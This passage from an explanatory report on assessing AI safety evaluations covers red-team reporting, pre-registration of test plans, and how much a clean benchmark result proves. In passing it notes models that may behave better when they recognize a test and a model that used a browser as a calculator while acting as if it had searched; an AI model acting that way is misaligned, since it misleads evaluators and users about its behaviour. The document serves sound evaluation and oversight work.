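Developers can also reply that they weigh many kinds of evidence and that no formula would do this well. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended high thresholds, arguing that benchmarks don't require long memory or continuous learning, so a model can score well and still be of limited practical use. If so, the company's case has to rest on something other than the benchmarks. Reed and colleagues accept that overall judgment can be justified, but suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and revise it openly if they learn something new.

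The most important reply is that several companies no longer rely on their models lacking dangerous abilities. By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that safeguards kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 although it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

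Stein-Perlman's objection to the biology tests is much weaker when a company concedes that its model has the ability being tested. The company is then claiming that its safeguards are sufficient, and a reader can still ask what would have refuted that claim, for example how often attackers would have to get past the safeguards before the company held the model back. Much of the evidence on how often attackers succeed comes from red teams.

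### Reading a red-team report

McCaslin and colleagues caution that their standard is not sufficient for red-teaming, and Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) covers only automated evaluations. Readers of red-team reports therefore need some questions of their own.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | The number of testers and their relevant skills | "External experts", with no further description |
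| For how many hours? | Person-hours for each kind of attack | Only a start date and an end date |
| With what access? | The model version, the safeguards that were on and any usage limits | Less access than a determined attacker could get |
| Did the developer close the scope in advance? | Testers could follow up problems that were not on the list | A fixed list of harms, followed by a general conclusion |
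| Did anyone retest the fixes? | The testers attacked again, using new variations | "We have addressed the issues found" |

Person-hours are more informative than dates because eight days of testing could mean one person working part-time or a team of 20. For example, STREAM's sample wording on bypassing safeguards gives a figure of 240 person-hours over six weeks. Retesting with new variations matters because a fix may cover only the prompts the red team used.

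Outside testers sometimes describe their access clearly. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) had 10 business days with the model and could see its reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said that it had tested an early snapshot and that its observations dated from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. A red team could disclose the same things in a few sentences, though neither of these exercises was mainly red-teaming.

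The most useful sentence in a report may be about what the testers didn't do. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio wrote that it had not systematically assessed how well the safeguards resist jailbreaking and was therefore uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around them. Someone who knew only that a biosecurity group had tested the model might have assumed that the group had done this assessment.

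The exact wording of a clean result also matters. Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and its value as evidence depends on how many people looked and for how long.

Evaluation reports often leave out information about the testers and their access. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a template covering who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each topic, from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how auditors were chosen and paid.

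In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that automatically gathers published results. It covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on many kinds of benchmarks, not only safety ones. Of the entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

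Of these tools, STREAM is the most useful for judging a developer's argument from its benchmarks, and Audit Cards are the most useful for judging an outside assessment. A reader who doubts a particular score can use Evaluation Cards to see whether anyone else has measured it.

### A worked reading: Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy such a weapon. The claim is narrow, since Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and relies on safeguards to keep that risk low.

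Finding out what would have refuted the claim is much harder. Anthropic set "benchmarks of notable capability" for its automated tests, and the model exceeded most of them.

| Test | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 pathogens |
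| Modeling and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded for design and prediction |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Score of a standard protein model | Exceeded |

Only the last two tests bear directly on CB-2, and Anthropic calls them early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". Poor scores could have helped rule out the danger, but the model scored well, and good scores could not establish that the danger was present. The decision therefore depended on the people who had worked with the model.

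Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic doesn't say whether several 4s would have changed the decision, or how many it would take.

Another exercise arguably points the other way. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this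 scenario, but noted that specialists were still somewhat better at spotting technical problems. The specialists may also have been well short of world-leading. Even so, the exercise was meant to show whether such teams could match world-leading specialists, and Anthropic doesn't say what outcome would have counted as a match.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so a reader should check whether Anthropic settled the new wording before it saw the results.

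Anthropic describes its elicitation in detail. On the RNA test, for example, the model made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), while the human participants had two to three hours. The red-teaming is the weak point because people generally used an earlier snapshot of the model, with its safeguards removed. Anthropic gives the model's scientific weaknesses as the reason for placing it below CB-2, but suspects they were somewhat more pronounced in the snapshot than in the final model. Although it saw similar weaknesses in the final model, it acknowledges that the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

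The comparisons vary in quality. The RNA test has an unusually good human baseline of 57 leading people in the field. But part of the final argument is that the model does not significantly improve on the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5, and that part is only as convincing as the earlier judgment.

Anthropic reports several things it could have left out: the chemist's 0, its change to the software for one virology test, and its reasons for planning to drop the DNA test. But it doesn't say how many hours the experts spent red-teaming, and it reports no outside judgment on CB-2 comparable to METR's on AI research.

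On this evidence, Anthropic's conclusion is plausible. Reviewers found that the model made errors of scale and guessed at yields and doses, which a substitute for a leading specialist would be less likely to do. These findings are better evidence than any of the benchmark scores, but they support the conclusion only moderately because they come from a small group that probably used a weaker version of the model. Anthropic also applied the same expanded biological safeguards as it had for Mythos 5, so the release didn't depend on this judgment alone. A regulator or customer who could ask the company only one question should ask what expert findings would have changed its decision.

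## Check whether the plan was fixed before the results

Even if Anthropic now said which expert findings would have changed its conclusion about Mythos 5.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had decided this before seeing the results. Pre-registration would settle that question, because testers file a dated plan in advance, somewhere they can't quietly change it. A filed plan makes it much harder to move a threshold, swap a scorer or report the best of five runs without anyone noticing, though it doesn't fix a badly designed test.

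Medical researchers have had a large public registry for clinical trials since 2000. In AI safety evaluation, according to Gringras, pre-registration is "virtually non-existent".

### What the plan must contain

A good plan is specific enough that an outsider could tell if the testers broke it. The table uses the earlier example of a test that a model passes if at most 4 of its 200 outputs are harmful. The details are invented.

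| Part of the plan | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "The release candidate" | The exact saved version, and a promise to retest if it changes |
| Prompts | "A representative set of harmful requests" | 200 requests drawn at random from a fixed list of 5,000 |
| Elicitation | "Best efforts" | Three engineers for two weeks beforehand, then one attempt per request with the listed tools |
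| Scorer | "Expert review" | A named judge model with its full instructions, and two people to re-mark 50 answers |
| Threshold | "A low harm rate" | A pass if at most 4 of the 200 outputs are harmful |
| Stopping rule | "Until the results are stable" | All 200 requests, with no early pass |
| Exclusions | "Invalid outputs removed" | Only outputs that are still empty after three tries |
| Consequence | "Will inform the release decision" | After a fail, no release until there is a fix and the model passes one retest: at most 20 harmful outputs on 1,000 new requests |

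Exclusions can decide the result. Suppose the testers find 6 harmful outputs and then discard 2 as invalid. A team that is always willing to do this has in effect raised the limit from 4 to 6, which more than doubles the chance that the earlier model with a 3% harm rate will pass.

The consequence of failing needs as much care as the threshold. If the developer's fix does nothing and the retest is another 200 requests with the same limit, the 3% model passes at least one of the two tests about 48% of the time. With two retests, the figure rises to about 63%. The larger retest in the table keeps it to about 30%. In their audit of outdated models in academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor tied each possible range of results to particular wording in the abstract. A developer could do the same for the conclusion of its system card.

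Most of these items also appear in a template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). The paper mainly covers behavioral experiments that use AI models as participants, but safety tests involve much the same choices. Researchers using the template would give the model's exact version and include the prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can change the answers. If another model grades the answers, they would also give its version and instructions.

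To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. The experiment covered every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, 2,430 in all. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked reasonable-looking combinations to show that models are as prone to anchoring as people, or that they aren't prone to it at all.

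### Who holds the plan and how to date it

If a test contains nothing dangerous, the testers can upload the plan to a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which records the upload time. They can keep the plan hidden until they publish the results.

A plan for a biological weapons test is harder to handle because it may contain test questions that aren't safe to publish. A developer could lodge such a plan confidentially in five steps:

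1. The testers save the whole plan, including prompts and scoring instructions, as a single file.
2. They compute its hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one comma in the file would produce a different hash, and nobody can work out the contents of the plan from the hash.
3. They publish the hash or have an independent service timestamp it.
4. Before the first run, they give the file itself to an outside body, such as a government AI security institute or the auditor.
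5. After the test, the outside body checks the file against the hash, compares the plan with the report and publishes a statement about any differences.

Tools for fixing a plan in advance already exist. *PROMPT* (2026), a protocol for testing the prompts of clinical AI systems, has researchers lock their prompts, random seeds and decision rules before they call the model, and its archive on OSF includes hashes. A small open-source tool called PRML produces a hash and a timestamp automatically. Its developer acknowledges on the *PRML* page at Manifund, a crowdfunding site, that these prove only that the criteria came before the result, not that the result is correct. The tool also can't yet link a plan to the run that followed it.

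Researchers have to register their plan before they have results, not just before they publish. Gringras and Salahshoor state that they registered their audit before posting the preprint, but this doesn't by itself show that they registered it before analyzing the data. A reviewer would also want to see when the analysis began.

A developer could also cheat by submitting several plans, one with a limit of 2 and another with a limit of 6, and later revealing only the one that fits the results. The outside body should therefore confirm that it received only one plan. Better still, it could draw the 200 prompts itself and hand them over only after receiving the plan, so that the testers can't try them beforehand.

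### Comparing the plan with the report

The best model for this comparison is *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), which checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked for a plan dated before the trial began, or for a later version with a log of changes. If there was none, the researcher used the registry entry as it stood before the trial. The researcher then listed every outcome specified in the plan, searched the report for each one, and looked for reported outcomes that weren't in the plan. A second researcher checked the work and a senior one repeated it. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

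Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting guidelines that these trials broke. A registry is evidently of limited use unless someone compares its entries with the reports and acts on the differences.

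A reviewer of a safety evaluation can likewise go through the plan line by line, then check the report for tests and exclusions that the plan didn't mention. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it, but a reviewer deciding whether to trust a model should also judge the reasons.

A deviation from the plan is acceptable if the testers disclose it and would have made it whatever the results were. For example, if the provider withdraws the judge model halfway through the test, the testers can switch to another judge, have it re-mark all the answers, and report how often the two judges agreed on the first half. But if they find 6 harmful outputs, they shouldn't recheck only those 6 and decide that two were borderline. The scorer may have been too strict on those two, but it may also have been too lenient elsewhere, so the testers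 should re-mark all 200 outputs and report both totals.

### A registered study that had to change

Gringras's study of scaffolds and answer formats is a good AI example because the plan turned out to contain a serious mistake. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules, the main statistical model and a margin of two percentage points within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. The plan included 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy, but they tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Answers to such questions don't show whether a model flatters its users.

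Gringras had already collected some data when this came to light. Gringras then added 500 real sycophancy questions through an addendum to the registration, and kept the old ones to check whether scaffolds interfere with ordinary factual recall. Gringras had a good reason for the change, since the original questions would have been wrong whatever the models had answered. But registration did not prevent the mistake. Someone can follow a registered plan faithfully and still measure the wrong thing, so a reviewer also needs to read the questions.

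Gringras had made four specific predictions about how scaffolds would affect particular benchmarks. The results confirmed only one, that a scaffold with a second agent as critic would reduce sycophancy, and that prediction was tested on the questions added in the addendum. A skeptical reviewer should therefore compare the date of the addendum with the date of the first answers to those questions. Because Gringras had registered the other three predictions, readers can see that they failed.

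The paper also includes a log of nine deviations. Gringras marks four as resolved, meaning that the final version follows the plan after all. The other five still stand:

- Gringras added a sixth model, before unblinding the results.
- Answers from scaffolded models had a limit of 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048, because of a configuration error.
- The main analysis used only the short versions of the prompts, a point the plan had left open.
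- Gringras checked the results under 18 main and 384 exploratory combinations of analytic choices, while the plan had promised between 1,000 and 2,000.
- A different statistical model replaced the registered one.

The last of these is the hardest to assess, because the diagnostics showing how well the registered model fitted are no longer available. Map-reduce had such a large effect that the choice of model probably made no difference to it, but the choice could matter for the two scaffolds with effects of less than one point.

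Gringras followed a second registration much less closely. It covered a later experiment that was supposed to use a fresh sample of questions, but all 600 also appeared in the main study. Gringras didn't run the registered statistical tests either, and calls the results purely descriptive. The paper discloses all this, but its overview of the data still lists the experiment as pre-registered. A reader who saw only that label would trust the experiment too much.

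### Does pre-registration work in other fields?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones had. In 12 of the later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which they might have presented as the main result if they had been free to choose.

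This is a before-and-after comparison, and a lot else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, so a new drug had less room to improve outcomes, and the institute became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both points and say they can't show that registration caused the drop. The start dates they list also show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so their researchers can't have registered them there at the outset.

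Comparing registered and unregistered studies from the same period avoids some of these problems, although researchers who choose to register may differ from those who don't. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined registered reports in psychology, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before there are any results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Part of this gap may arise because psychologists use registered reports for ideas they are less sure of. Part of it also comes from the journal's promise to publish, which ordinary pre-registration doesn't include.

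Studies of ordinary pre-registration are less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology papers that had won a prize or badge for pre-registering with similar papers that hadn't pre-registered. The proportion of positive results was no lower in the pre-registered papers, although their samples were larger. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favor the drug, even after controlling for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship.

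An economics study suggests why the results differ so much. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. An earlier version of the paper reported no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies overall, but significantly less p-hacking in registered studies that had a complete analysis plan. Many registrations had no such plan, or one too vague to constrain the analysis. Careful economists may simply be more likely to write complete plans, so this doesn't prove that the plans helped, but it fits the other evidence. Registration alone seems to achieve little, though it probably helps when the plan is detailed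 and somebody checks it.

None of these researchers randomly assigned studies to be pre-registered or not, and none looked at AI. A drug company usually wants to find an effect, while an AI developer usually wants to find no danger, so if pre-registration works in AI, it should lead to more reported failures rather than more null results. The larger samples in pre-registered psychology studies may be the more relevant finding for AI, since a small test can easily miss a problem.

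### Protocols for AI

Carro, Burnell and colleagues believe their *PREP-Eval* is the first full step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations that includes pre-registration. Its six phases are setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analyzing the data and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before the main data collection, and add a final report explaining every deviation at the end of the sixth. They can make the plan public, keep it private or share it only with a trusted third party or review board. McCaslin and colleagues had already recommended pre-registration in STREAM, but Carro and colleagues note that such earlier recommendations gave few details on how to do it.

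The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and Carro and colleagues doubt that it covers everything a large developer has to do for a frontier model. More importantly for a safety reviewer, they leave out how to use the results to decide about deployment. A developer could follow every step without committing to what it would do after a bad result, so a regulator that adopted PREP-Eval would need to require that commitment. It is also too early to say whether the protocol improves evaluations, because Carro and colleagues illustrate it only with five studies that other researchers had already completed and one hypothetical case.

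Adoption seems slow. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI research venues did not require pre-registration. Reuel and colleagues designed the Evaluation Cards tool around what evaluators publish and left commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government testing program, asks participants to publish the thresholds they use, but PRML's developer read all 29 of the program's published case studies and could work out the decision rule in only 3. The developer has an interest in finding such a gap, but the case studies are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

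### Objections

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make pre-registration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many versions people try. One objection is that pre-registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since a dishonest team could run the whole test in private, find a version that the model passes and then register it. An honest team could do much the same by accident, because testers need pilot runs to find out whether their prompts work. Researchers should therefore disclose their pilot runs as well, including how many prompts and models they tried. They could still lie, but putting a specific false statement on record is riskier than staying silent.

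A stronger safeguard is to register a test for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, it registered the whole procedure, including rules for which future models would qualify, and then applied it to six models that came out later. Piloting could not have shown how those six would do. An AI developer could also fix the evaluation for its next model before training finishes.

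The next model may be so capable that the old test is useless. Vaccaro suggests agreeing on rules for this in advance, for example that the testers will switch to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. For a test of dangerous abilities, the plan should also prevent the developer from ignoring the high score on the easier questions.

Another objection is that a fixed plan would hinder red-teaming, where testers need to follow up whatever looks promising. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work or very short deadlines, and some outside testers get only a few days. But a red team can leave its attacks open and still register how many hours it will spend, what access it will have, what scale it will use to rate severity and what the developer will do about a severe finding.

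A plan matters much more when a red team reports that it found nothing serious than when it reports a working jailbreak. The developer can reproduce a jailbreak whether or not the tester planned to look for it, but if the team found nothing serious, readers need to know that it didn't redefine "serious" along the way. Planning also doesn't seem to make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

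The most fundamental objection comes from Rubin (2020), who argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that openness at the time of publication can serve the same purpose as preregistration. In Rubin's view, readers need to know whether the reported analysis is better than the alternatives, and it matters little which one the researchers originally planned. Researchers can help readers judge this by explaining their choices, publishing their data, materials and code, and showing whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. In Rubin's example, a researcher tests whether 20 colors of jelly bean are linked to acne and reports only the result for green, which appears to be linked. If the data are public, any reader can see that the researcher also tested the other 19 colors.

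Rubin is right that a plan is no substitute for this. A reader learns more from Gringras's comparison of formats and scorers than they could have from a single planned analysis. But Rubin's argument depends on the published record being complete, and Rubin acknowledges that researchers could delete the results for the other colors. A developer that reports only the best of five runs could publish the code and every output from that run without revealing the other four. Vaccaro makes a similar reply to people who think open-source code is enough.

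Developers also have good reasons to keep the prompts and outputs of their most dangerous tests secret, so the openness that Rubin describes is least available for these tests, and a lodged plan is most useful. An auditor who has complete logs of every run needs a lodged plan less, provided there is some way to confirm that the logs are complete.

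## Work out how much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers register a good plan, follow it exactly and send a model 520 prompts, and the developer truthfully reports no harmful outputs. How much this clean result proves depends on how often an unsafe model would also give 520 harmless answers. For a simple test, a reader can work that out with a pocket calculator.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests often used to test whether models refuse, has 520 prompts. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec's research lab, uses it as the example in most of the calculations below. The math is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and medical researchers have used the central result for decades.

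### The chance of a false pass

If a model's harm rate is p, the chance of a harmless output on any one prompt is 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all n outputs are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a test of 520 prompts, this is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. If 1 in 1,000 is too high to be safe, more than half of such models would get a false pass. To bring the chance below 5%, the testers would need 2,995 prompts, almost six times as many.

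The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a p of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a higher harm rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3. For 520 prompts the shortcut gives 0.58%, very close to the exact figure. It works well for more than about 30 trials.

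The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the harm rate is below 0.57%, since that chance also depends on what the reader believed before the test. A rate of 0.57% isn't necessarily low either, since a model with that rate would give about 5,700 harmful outputs per million requests like those in the test.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to report this kind of bound, using the rule of three, when no patient in the trials had a particular side effect. If none of 1,500 patients had it, the company has to allow for a rate of up to 1 in 500.

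When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In an AI test, thoroughness depends partly on the scorer. If the scorer misses half of all harmful outputs, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 500 will look like one with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The upper bound from 520 prompts then doubles to about 1.1%.

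### How far a clean result should change your mind

Safe models also get clean results, so a reader needs the likelihood ratio as well as the chance of a false pass. Kaur compares an unsafe model with one whose harm rate is half as high, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. If the unsafe model's harm rate is p and the test has n prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ. For 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, a clean result lowers the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to 44%.

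| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring this below 5% | Likelihood ratio of a clean result on 520 prompts | Chance of "unsafe" afterwards, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 0.997 | 49.9% |

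A clean result is strong evidence of safety in the top row and almost no evidence in the bottom two. The ratio also depends on what counts as safe. If a safe model never gave a harmful output, the ratio in the second row would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to 37%.

How low the ratio needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should require a ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

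Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output in the same 520 prompts. The single harmful output is the stronger evidence when the unsafe rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000, and the clean result is stronger above that rate. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, for example, the unsafe model should give about five harmful outputs and the safer one two or three, so getting only one is evidence for the safer model. The comparison is correct, but it doesn't mean that a clean result can cancel out a serious failure. One reproducible harmful output proves that the model can produce it, which may be all a regulator needs to know if the output helps someone make a weapon.

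### Prompts that resemble one another

These figures assume the prompts are independent, but testers often write many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse nine rewordings of it. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to others. With a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

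Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For families of m similar prompts, the design effect is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between families. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, this is the full number of prompts, and if ρ is 1, it is the number of families.

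With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. This correction is rough, so for careful work Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family. With the same assumptions, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, and the chance that an AI model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 passes rises from 59% to 77%.

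In practice, the correction for related questions ranges from small to very large. *FUSE* (2026) found that a set of 200 questions about dangerous capabilities contained 162 effectively distinct ones. All the repetition came from one source of laboratory questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, Anthropic, 2024) examined ordinary ability benchmarks. On one with several questions about each passage, the true margin of error was 3.05 times what it would have been with independent questions, which is like having about a ninth as many questions. On another, which repeated mathematics problems in many languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Safety testers who translate their prompts to get a bigger sample may therefore gain less than they expect. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 25,028 rows of data from 500 questions were equivalent to about 800 to 1,300 independent rows, depending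 on the method.

Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent either. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that on four of them the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many responses were bad. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a bad response (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but not the share of responses that are bad, which matters more to users.

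### Prompts unlike real use

A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. If harm occurs mainly on requests the testers didn't include, it could be very common in real use, whatever the sample size. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are unrealistic, because a test of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

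OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares results on the company's "Challenging Prompts" test with what happened after release. The test uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had clean results on extremism, but in real use the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The lower figure probably comes from only a couple of cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the test showed no increase. Across several releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The test predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as many as guessing would.

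Their alternative is to take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write another. This method predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases, but its estimate of the actual rate can be far off. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate of this behavior for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Outside reviewers rarely have a company's private conversations, but they can do something similar with public ones. Using 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, Williams and colleagues got estimates that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

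Most realistic prompts give the model little opportunity to do harm. In real use, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 3.7 of every 100,000 responses. A test on 520 randomly chosen conversations would miss this 98% of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% would take about 81,000 conversations. Targeted prompts find such problems with far fewer trials, but they don't show how often users will encounter them.

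### A red-team campaign is one trial

An expert red-teamer might send a model 100 prompts, choosing each one in light of the last answer. Under Kaur's approach, this campaign counts as one trial rather than 100, because the prompts depend on one another. A second trial requires starting again with a different person, or with an automated attacker that has no memory of the first attempt. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 45%.

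Even so, a few campaigns can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if they succeed much more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur measures this difference, or discrimination, in bits. One bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If a campaign succeeds with probability q₁ on an unsafe model and q₀ on a safe one, a failed campaign provides log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits.

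In the earlier red-team example, with success rates of 90% and 10%, a clean result provides log₂(0.9 / 0.1), or 3.17 bits, of evidence, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if an unsafe model produced harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe model did so half as often.

| Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Failed campaigns | Evidence of safety in bits | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
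|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 9 |
| 50% | 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 | 1 |

The team in the second row has the lowest success rate on unsafe models, but it almost never succeeds against a safe one, so its failure is better evidence of safety than a single failure by the team in the third row.

These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating the success rate on unsafe models requires a positive control, and the estimate will be too high if the real target behaves better because it recognizes the test. The success rate on safe models is even harder to estimate, because the testers need a model they already know is safe. If they know only that this rate is at most 30%, using 30% in the formula gives a cautious answer.

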